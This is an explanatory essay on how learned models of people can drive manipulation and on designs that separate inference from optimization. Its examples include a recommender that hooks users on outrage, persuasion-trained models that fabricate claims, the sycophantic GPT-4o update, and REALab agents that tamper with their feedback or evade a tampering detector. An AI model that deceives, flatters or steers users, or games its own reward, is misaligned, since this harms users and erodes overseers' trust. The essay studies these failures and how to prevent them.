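# Using a learned model of people for inference while keeping it out of optimization

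## How a model of people becomes a way to influence them

Many AI systems learn to predict people. A news app predicts which stories a reader will open, and developers train chatbots partly on predictions of which answers users will like. A *human model* is any learned representation that predicts what people want, believe, choose or approve of. It may be a separate program, or a pattern that arose inside a larger network without an engineer designing it. AI systems need human models to be of much use. An assistant could hardly carry out a vague request, for example, without some idea of what people usually mean by it. But a system can also use this knowledge to influence people, and researchers have proposed several designs meant to let it use a human model for understanding people but not for influencing them.

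*Inference* means using the human model to work out what a person wants or will do. *Optimization* means choosing actions, or adjusting a system in training, to raise a score.

Centaur is an example of how good models of people have become. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. When tested on people whose data it had not seen, Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64 percent to the choice they made, compared with about 57 percent for the specialised models that psychologists use for such tasks. Centaur can also run with no person present, taking its own earlier choices as input, and in a gambling task run this way it earned about as much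 as human players do. Binz and colleagues want to use it to develop theories of the mind. But a planner needs to predict how people would respond to situations that have not yet been tried on anyone, and a simulator like Centaur will give an answer for any situation described to it.

A system's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that takes in a situation and puts out an action, such as a headline to show or a reply to write. The *reward* is a number that scores actions or their results. In reinforcement learning, developers improve a policy by letting it act and then adjusting it to favor actions that led to more reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training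 makes the higher-rated responses more likely. A planner can also optimize without training, by comparing possible courses of action and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward.

A reward is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure, and strong optimization tends to lead to cases where the two differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines *reward hacking* as behaviour that maximizes the stand-in while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. A rough test is whether the designers would reject the method if they understood it. A tutoring program scored on its pupils' exam results would be reward hacking if it gave them the exam answers in advance.

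### One prediction, two uses

The prediction "this user will click after seeing X" corresponds to P(click | X), the probability of a click given that the app shows X. In inference, X is whatever the app happened to show, and the click is evidence of what the user wants. If a reader keeps opening reports about her own town and skipping the national news, the model supports the guess that she wants local news.

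Optimization uses the same formula in the other direction, searching every available X for the one that makes P(click | X) largest. The model doesn't change, and nothing in it separates good reasons for a click from bad ones. An item may score highly because it tells the reader something she needs, because its headline is misleading, or because it reaches her late at night when she is anxious. A model that captures all of these reasons predicts better than one that misses some, so making a model of people more accurate for understanding them will usually make it more effective for steering them too.

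Often this does little harm. If what the reader wants doesn't change and she can judge what she is shown, a search for things she will click on mostly finds things she likes. Problems arise when the system can get clicks by deceiving her, or when what it shows her changes what she will want next.

### A two-day news app

A small example makes the second difficulty exact. An app serves one user for two days and each day shows either a balanced feed or an outrage feed. The user starts out "mixed". A mixed user gives 6 clicks to a balanced feed and 5 to an outrage feed. If the app shows outrage on day 1, the user is "hooked" by day 2, and a hooked user gives only 2 clicks to a balanced feed but 10 to an outrage feed. There are four possible plans:

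| Day 1 | Day 2 | User on day 2 | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | Mixed | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Balanced | Outrage | Mixed | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Outrage | Balanced | Hooked | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Outrage | Outrage | Hooked | 5 + 10 = 15 |

A planner that maximizes total clicks shows outrage twice. This loses a click on day 1, because the mixed user slightly prefers the balanced feed, but it produces a hooked user, who gives 10 clicks on day 2, while a mixed user gives at most 6. The reward has no term for hooking the user, but the planner still has what the literature calls a control incentive over the user's state, meaning that influencing that state would raise its score.

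The planner causes harm here because its human model is accurate. If it had a cruder model that assumed the user stays mixed whatever she sees, it would expect 6 clicks from balance and 5 from outrage on both days. It would then choose balance both times and not try to change her.

The app's records would not look alarming either. On day 2 they show that the reader chose outrage over balance by 10 clicks to 2 and that the app gave her what she chose. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a recommender system learns continuously, it becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. The paper adds that a recommender can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. The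 hooked user is easier to predict because her two numbers are far apart, while the mixed user's are nearly equal. She is also easier to satisfy, if clicks are the measure, and *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) says that any system that optimizes over a long horizon has a direct incentive to make users so.

Whether the plan counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. A publisher who took clicks as a sign that readers were well served would reject it, but if the publisher only wanted clicks, only the reader would have a complaint.

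### Training against a simulated audience

The app's numbers are invented, but *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether optimizing against people's responses has such effects in practice. It used two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to be persuasive and to stay faithful to the source, and they wrote two versions for each item. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulated an audience of twenty people with different life stories. Each simulated person read both versions, wrote down some thoughts and picked one of the versions.

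In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience had picked and the reasoning that had led to it. The second method, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. It therefore trained a policy and a human model in the same network. On average, it produced somewhat larger gains than imitation alone in all three jobs.

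The table gives the text-feedback results. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the same model before training, so 50 percent means no gain. The last two columns give the share of messages that a larger model, GPT-4o, flagged. It flagged sales pitches likely to count as deceptive under US consumer law and, in the other two tasks, messages with figures absent from the source.

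| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows and nearly tripled for Qwen's social media posts. Individual falsehoods were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and another changed a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80.

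The table shows no fixed relationship between deception and success. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in success, while Llama's posts won more often and became more accurate. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with bare demographic profiles, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased, but the rate of invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average. Most messages had none of these problems before or after training.

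Simulated people's preferences may also differ from real people's, so El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to 38 human participants. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, very close to the simulated figure. This is good evidence that the gains carry over to people, though it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them. Every audience member chose only once, so the experiment could not show anyone becoming hooked.

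*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the link between falsehood and reward. In the experiment, small Qwen models acted as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims were easy to spot. A larger model played the juror and gave its probability of conviction after each of three speeches, and the reward was essentially the rise in that probability. Against a stubborn juror who began at 10 percent, the smallest prosecutor raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterward. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

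Wei and colleagues then compared 8,800 transcripts, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. Fabrication, misrepresentation and direct pressure on the juror's beliefs were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final probability. Logical argument was also associated with higher probabilities. The reward did not distinguish among these tactics, so training could reinforce whichever was easiest to find. Intent to deceive seems not to have been necessary, because the trained models also became worse at recognizing fabricated claims as false. Penalizing each forbidden tactic cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter during training. One weakness of the study is that the same model acted as juror and as the auditor that counted the tactics, so any blind spot it has would affect both measurements.

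### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and, by OpenAI's description, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

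User ratings played a part in this. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

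Users' reactions influenced the model a second time when OpenAI chose which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with employees that the company tested several candidates on a sample of users. People preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures and chose it. Picking the version that users respond to best is itself a form of optimization, so even perfectly trained candidates would have been subject to it.

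OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may well help against flattery that people soon tire of. But the news app example is a reason for some caution, because there the planner that looks further ahead is the one that hooks the user, and by day 2 her clicks would be mistaken for satisfaction.

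Some people did remain attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 and, after complaints, restored access to GPT-4o for paying users, some of whom said they preferred its warmth. By the time OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it on a given day. We cannot tell from their choices alone whether they had always wanted a warm chatbot or came to want one by using GPT-4o. The app's records on day 2 have the same limitation.

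Human ratings can teach a model to flatter, but what it learns depends a good deal on who gives the ratings and what they think they are judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human judgments between pairs of answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate. The collections differed most when the user had made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

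Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that information about the user had the largest effect of anything they measured in deployed conditions. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Some of this increase was probably a response to personal conversation in general, because another person's chat histories also raised the rate. Still, a system needs this kind of profile for inference, and a model that can tell its users apart could learn, if trained on their feedback, to flatter only those who reward it.

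## What it means to keep a human model out of optimization

Designs meant to let a system understand people without steering them differ in what they remove. The developers of the news app could do any of the following:

- Give the app no human model. It might list stories in order of publication, without predicting what anyone will open.
- Make sure that a feed can't alter its own rating. The app could show the reader one feed and ask her to rate another, drawn separately. If the feed she saw has put her in a generous mood, that does nothing for its own score.
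- Withhold credit for effects that pass through the reader. The planner could still predict that outrage will hook her, but the extra clicks of a hooked reader would not count towards a plan's score.
- Train a program that only forecasts clicks, using records that its own forecasts did not influence. It would then gain nothing in training from making readers more predictable.

An app with no human model lacks the information it would need to steer anyone. The other designs keep that information but change what training or planning rewards.

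Penalties on induced preference shifts, meaning changes in what a person wants that the system's actions caused, keep the human model inside the optimization. The planner uses the model to predict how each plan would change the reader, and it deducts points for the change. In the two-day example, hooking the reader gains 3 clicks over the best alternative, so a penalty worth 4 clicks would prevent it and a penalty worth 2 would not. The planner would also still gain from any change that raises clicks but that the penalty doesn't count as a shift. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) also distinguishes an agent that does not aim to affect people's preferences from one that tries to keep them constant.

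### Doing without a human model

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argued for avoiding human models altogether. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, systems that could do most kinds of intellectual work, and wanted safety researchers to put more effort into designs that do not model people.

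Much of Kumar and Garrabrant's case is about checking a system's work. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and engineers inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows a lot about transit and nothing about the engineers, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If it also models the engineers, it may have fitted the design partly to what they tend to approve of, so their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, which raises the student's score but makes it a worse measure of how well they know the material.

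They also worried about bugs. If a programming error reversed the sign of a system's objective, the result would probably be worse for an objective about human preferences than for one about solving puzzles. A system that malfunctions in some other way could use a good psychological model to predict its overseers' mistakes. A more speculative worry was that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

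Kumar and Garrabrant did not think their arguments were decisive. They accepted that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave these difficulties much more weight. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and picking out the behaviour we want takes a great deal of information. A system that has this information already models people well, whether or not anyone built it a separate human model. Leaving the information out makes the system less useful, so avoiding human models only works if developers are willing to accept that loss.

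Shah also expects good oversight of a system's reasoning, and not only of its results, to make the system considerably safer. But a system trained on feedback about its reasoning will learn a good deal about the people who provide it, so keeping human models out could mean giving up one of the better ways of catching a system that reasons badly.

In a 2021 debate with Shah, Garrabrant gave a reason that the original essay had left out. He argued that overseers might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but that it is much harder to tell whether a system thinking about people is doing so honestly, because honest help and manipulation draw on the same knowledge. Shah agreed that this was harder but was more optimistic that overseers could do it.

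Their practical views were closer than this suggests. Shah wanted developers to apply AI to science and engineering more than to sales and marketing, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a system that does scientific work without modelling people. Garrabrant saw only a small probability that systems without human models would be enough to get the world safely through the arrival of advanced AI, but thought the possibility deserved far more attention than it was getting. They disagreed mostly about how far people will be able to oversee systems that model humans.

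Assistants and recommender systems can hardly avoid human models, because their work is about people. The language models behind today's assistants already contain human models. Developers *pretrain* language models to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing, which is hard to do without some grasp of what the writer wants and believes. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world.

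These ready-made human models may help with oversight. Evaluators sometimes misunderstand what a system has done and so give misleading feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting their feedback by modelling what they believed, and suggests using the internal representations of large pretrained models to do this.

### Control incentives

Developers who can't remove the knowledge can still try to remove the reward for using it. To check whether a design does this, researchers often draw a *causal influence diagram*. Its nodes stand for the system's decisions, the scores it tries to raise (called utilities) and other relevant facts about the world. An arrow into a decision means the system has that information when it decides. Any other arrow means that the node it starts from directly affects the node it points to. The arrows never form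 a loop.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive over attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects test results. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no control incentive over illness, because putting a lecture online doesn't affect who is ill.

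The exact definition compares two expected scores. Let D be the decision, X the variable in question and U the total score. Write X_d for the value X would take if the decision were d. Then U(X_d) is the score the system would get if X took that value while its actual decision stayed the same. The system has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that can arise and some alternative decision d for which

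E[U(X_d) | situation] ≠ E[U | situation].

In other words, if we changed only X, to what a different decision would have made it, the expected score would change.

Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test that needs only the diagram. A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive over X if and only if one can follow the arrows from the decision to X and from X to a utility:

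D → … → X → … → U

A control incentive can exist only if there is such a path, and whether it does then depends on the numbers. Developers can check for a path before they train anything because, as *Incentives from a causal perspective* points out, this kind of analysis does not require a full understanding of a system's internal workings.

### The test applied to the news app

We can treat the app's two-day plan as a single decision. The plan directly affects the clicks on both days. It also affects whether the reader is mixed or hooked on day 2, which affects that day's clicks, so there is a path from the plan through the reader's state to the score. We can confirm the control incentive by counting clicks. The best plan, outrage on both days, earns 15 clicks. If the reader had still been mixed on day 2, the same two feeds would have earned 5 + 5 = 10, so the plan gets the other 5 clicks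 by hooking her.

Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign for a recommender of this kind. The developers learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and score recommendations against the frozen model. In the app, this means counting the clicks that a mixed reader would give on both days:

| Plan | Actual clicks | Clicks counted after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, then balanced | 12 | 12 |
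| Balanced, then outrage | 11 | 11 |
| Outrage, then balanced | 7 | 11 |
| Outrage, then outrage | 15 | 10 |

The planner now chooses the balanced feed twice and gets 3 fewer clicks. The reader's actual state no longer affects the score, so the path is broken and the planner no longer has a control incentive.

The arrow from the plan to the reader remains, however. Feeds still change her, but the planner gains nothing from it. The researchers later renamed the concept to make this distinction clear. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* explains that "instrumental control incentive" refers to control as a means to a goal, as opposed to control that arises as a side effect.

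The redesign also leaves a human model in the score. The planner still searches for feeds that do well with the frozen model, so a misleading headline that a mixed reader would click on scores as high as before. Clicks are themselves an effect on readers, so a score that excluded every such effect would leave the app nothing to optimize. Developers therefore have to decide which effects to exclude. For example, they might exclude changes in what the reader wants but still count her response to today's headlines.

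The diagram also has to include the right variables. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show how easily one can leave out the variable that matters. A simple diagram of a news recommender contains its recommendations, its records of the user's clicks and its rewards. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. To account for this, Kasirzadeh and Evans add the user's hidden interests to the diagram, with an arrow from each recommendation to later interests and another from interests to later clicks. The new diagram shows a path through the user's interests that the recommender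 could already have exploited when the simple diagram left it out.

The theorem covers a single decision, but researchers can apply it to each step of a longer task. *MONA* (2025) does this for ordinary reinforcement learning and for a form of myopic optimization that credits an action only with its immediate reward. At each step, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while a myopic agent has one over only the next state and the current reward. In *MONA* that reward includes a judge's approval, so the myopic agent has no incentive to win over the judge for later steps but can still gain by influencing the judge's opinion of the current one.

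### The argument for separation

The designs that leave a human model in place but withhold credit all rely on roughly the same argument:

1. A system steers people systematically only if training or planning credits it for doing so.
2. The design removes that credit.
3. Influence that earns no credit is mostly harmless.

If all three premises hold, a system can have an excellent human model and still do people little harm by influencing them.

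There is good evidence that credit can produce steering. In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize its simulated users with early recommendations, which made its later ones more successful. But premise 1 is the stronger claim that systematic steering needs credit. A system that pushed people in a consistent direction without any reward for doing so would refute it. Pretraining might produce such a system, because human writing is full of flattery and persuasion that a model could imitate. The artificial prosecutors that Wei and colleagues studied already fabricated some claims before training, but this is only weak evidence against the premise, since their role called for persuasion.

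Premise 2 fails if credit reaches the system by a route its designers overlooked. One such route is choosing which version to release based on how users respond, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A capable system might also rebuild the excluded human model from other data.

A less obvious failure can occur even when the diagram looks right. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a game company that matches new players with stronger opponents in order to sell weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate maces and buys one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. To prevent this, the company predicts purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. But the player has also learned something about fighting with a mace from watching it used. This skill and the inflated ranking always appear together in the company's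 data, so the data don't show which of them leads to the purchase. If the algorithm attributes the purchase to the skill, holding the ranking fixed makes no difference, and the algorithm keeps promoting the mace. More varied data would help, since some players might learn to use a mace without overrating it. But Armstrong and Gorman expect the problem to arise whenever the protected variable shares information with variables that still count.

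Premise 3 could be false even if the design works as intended. It depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that influence nobody aimed for does little harm. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalize them. A recommender that isn't rewarded for changing this user's views would still show that content, because the user most wants to see it.

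## Decoupled approval, or rating actions the system did not take

A system that learns from people's ratings can get higher ratings by doing better work or by changing the people who rate it. Decoupled approval is a training method meant to remove the reward for changing them. The system carries out one action, a judge rates another that the system sampled separately, and training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely.

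*Approval* here means a judge's rating of how good an action is, including its expected later effects. In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over, and take the action with the highest estimate. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, explains why this might prevent manipulation. An agent that maximizes a person's future evaluation could gain by brainwashing her. But if she evaluates the agent's plans beforehand, she will give a plan to brainwash her a low score.

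An approval-directed agent still needs a model of the human judge, and it still searches for actions that do well according to that model. But it has no incentive to change the judge, because its objective is the approval of the judge as she is.

In practice, nobody can rate every action before an agent takes it. In a version that Christiano described by 2016, the system takes most actions without review. Occasionally it sends a person a description of an action instead of taking it, and it learns to choose actions that would score well if a person reviewed them.

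### Why some assumption about the judge is necessary

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied the more general problem of learning from rewards that may be wrong. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell whether the faulty reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

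They proved that no learning method can solve this problem without some limit on how rewards can go wrong. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any world, we can imagine a mirror world where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent would behave identically in both worlds because it sees the same things. If its true reward averages 0.9 per step in one world, it averages 0.1 in the other. So every method's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible method.

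Everitt and colleagues therefore assumed that at most q of the robot's possible situations give false readings. This doesn't help an ordinary learner much, because it learns the reward for standing in the shower only while standing there, so nothing contradicts the false reading. With what they called decoupled feedback, the robot can also learn about the shower from elsewhere, for example from stories or a person's careful evaluation. If it can observe the shower's reward from more than 2q situations, most of the readings must be right. With two faulty situations, readings from five different situations are enough.

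### The training method

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind combined decoupling with approval in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Ramana Kumar had argued a year earlier for doing without human models. The paper's method has the judge rate other actions in the current situation, which keeps the judge's attention on situations the system actually meets.

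*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the formal setting, a *corrupt-feedback decision process*. It consists of states of the world, actions that change the state, a true reward for each action in each state, and a corruption function. At each step the system may send the judge a *query*, and the corruption function turns the judge's true feedback into the feedback the system receives. For a personal assistant, the true reward represents what the user wanted before any manipulation, and corruption is the gap between that and what the user now reports.

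The simplest version of decoupled approval uses a policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts the numerical settings θ of a policy π to make highly rated actions more probable. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. In state s, the policy draws an action a and, independently, a query k. Both come from the same probabilities, so they will sometimes coincide.
2. The system carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
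3. The judge rates k, and the system receives this rating with whatever distortion a has caused.
4. Training changes the probability of k according to the rating received. It makes no update for a.

If the system always asked about the action it had just taken, this would be ordinary approval training, which we can call coupled approval.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the distortion. Write δ(s, k) for the judge's true rating of k in state s. Uesato and colleagues assume that

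observed rating = δ(s, k) + c(s′).

The offset c(s′) can be large, and the system's action can affect it through s′, but it must be the same whichever action the judge is rating.

Under this assumption, the offset makes no difference to the average update. The update is the observed rating times ∇ log π(k | s), the direction in which to move θ to make k more probable. Its expected value is

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

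We can separate the last two factors because s′ depends on a, and the system drew a and k independently. The final factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so a push that applies equally to every action can't make any of them more likely. On average, the policy changes as it would if the judge's ratings had arrived intact. Individual updates are noisier, so learning may take longer.

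In the news app example, suppose the reader is the judge and rates each feed by the number of clicks she would give it. (A proper approval rating would also count later effects, but clicks keep the arithmetic simple.) Each round starts with a new mixed reader, who would give the balanced feed 6 and the outrage feed 5. Suppose also that seeing the outrage feed makes readers rate every feed c points higher.

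With coupled approval, the reader rates the feed she has just seen. The balanced feed gets 6 and the outrage feed gets 5 + c, so the app learns to show outrage once c exceeds 1. With decoupled approval, c raises both feeds' average ratings equally. If the app shows outrage with probability p, the balanced feed averages 6 + pc and the outrage feed averages 5 + pc, so the balanced feed stays 1 point ahead however large c is.

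The judge doesn't have to recognize tampering for decoupled approval to work. Rohin Shah made this point in the Alignment Newsletter with the example of an assistant that learns from a file of satisfaction scores and could rewrite the file. When the judge rates the proposal to rewrite the file, she only has to notice that it doesn't help the user, not that it would corrupt the assistant's training.

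### Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also adapted *Q-learning*, in which the system keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the action and the query independently was not enough for this method.

They illustrate the problem with a system that has two actions. The judge's true rating is 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, but taking the bad action adds 10 to the next rating the system receives. While the bad action has the higher estimate, the system mostly takes it and mostly asks for ratings of it, so its estimate moves towards 10. The good action would get about 11 with the bonus, but the system rarely asks for ratings of it, so its estimate rises slowly. When that estimate overtakes the bad action's, the system switches to the good action and the bonus disappears. The good action then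 gets ratings of 1, so its estimate drops sharply and the bad action again has the higher estimate.

The query has no effect on the offset at any single step. But the two become correlated over the whole of training, because changes in the policy affect both which action the system takes and which one it asks about. The bad action receives credit through this correlation, which a causal diagram of one step would not show.

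The remedy is an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides each adjustment by the probability of the query. Rare queries then move their estimates further, so on average the offset raises every estimate by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences between the true ratings. The policy-gradient version doesn't need a separate correction because ∇ log π(k | s) equals ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s), which already includes the division.

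Each version of Q-learning ran 100 times on the two-action problem, with random initial estimates. With the correction, the system preferred the good action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none with coupled approval. The uncorrected version often worked if tampering was unlikely to begin with.

### Experiments in REALab

REALab, built by Kumar and colleagues, is a simulated 3D world in which an agent can physically interfere with its own feedback. The distance between two blocks on the floor stores the current rating. Moving one block changes the next reading, and moving the other changes every later reading in the episode. The blocks are a crude substitute for a judge whose opinions the agent can influence.

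The main task was to collect apples, with small ones worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 but ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. The judge was a neural network already trained on the task with the true rewards, and its ratings did not take tampering into account. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the rating the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the rating the judge had given.

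| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
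| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the ideal, since that agent received the true rewards directly and had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks. It still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched this rate and scored nearly as high.

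However, most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning appeared even without decoupling. Both coupled and decoupled approval agents used myopic optimization, as in *MONA*, with the judge's rating as the immediate reward. An ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. A coupled approval agent had no incentive to seek out the blocks, so it collected apples until its route happened to take it next to one, then picked the block up or threw it.

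The benefit of decoupling therefore depends on how often a system has chances to tamper while doing its job. An apple collector can usually avoid the blocks, but a news app or a chatbot affects its judge with almost everything it does. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about human supervisors, whom a system can more easily avoid influencing when its task is to move objects than when it has to talk to them.

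The agent with the penalty shows why detecting tampering may not be enough. Its detector, a neural network, had caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. When Uesato and colleagues trained a new agent against the detector, it eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

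Decoupling made a large difference in one further experiment and little in another. In the first, Uesato and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 small problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions, and made the offsets larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80 percent of what its judge could earn. Decoupled approval succeeded on all 1,000 problems and coupled approval on 35 percent. In the second, agents in REALab had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and the judge had itself learned to avoid tampering. All the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3 percent of episodes, whether or not their feedback was decoupled, while an ordinary agent tampered in 68 percent.

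The REALab results are averages over two training runs per method. Tampering rates mostly varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the gap between 18 and 6 percent is probably real. A more important limitation is that the experiments hardly tested what happens when the central assumption is false. The blocks can shift all later ratings by a constant or change a single reading, but they can't permanently raise the ratings of particular actions.

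### Changed tastes

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the observed rating specifically for queries about the same action. Flattery by a chatbot may or may not have this effect. If it only cheers the user up, she may rate every answer more generously. If it convinces her that her bad business plan is brilliant, she will rate answers that praise the plan higher and answers that criticize it lower.

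Outrage works in the second way in the original news app, where a hooked reader gives the balanced feed 2 instead of 6 and the outrage feed 10 instead of 5. Suppose again that each round starts with a new mixed reader, that the app shows her outrage with probability p, and that she then rates a separately drawn feed. The average ratings are

- outrage: 5(1 − p) + 10p = 5 + 5p
- balanced: 6(1 − p) + 2p = 6 − 4p

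Outrage has the higher average when 5 + 5p > 6 − 4p, which means when p is greater than 1/9.

| Probability of showing outrage | Balanced feed's average rating | Outrage feed's average rating | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.8 | 5.25 | Balanced |
| 1/9 | 5.56 | 5.56 | Neither |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 6.25 | Outrage |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 | Outrage |

The result depends on how often the app shows outrage at the start. If it shows outrage 5 percent of the time, training makes outrage rarer on average, and the balanced feed's lead grows. If it starts by choosing between the feeds at random, training makes outrage more common, more readers are hooked when they give ratings, and outrage's lead grows. The app is never rewarded for hooking the particular reader who gives a rating, but it learns from a population of readers it has already changed.

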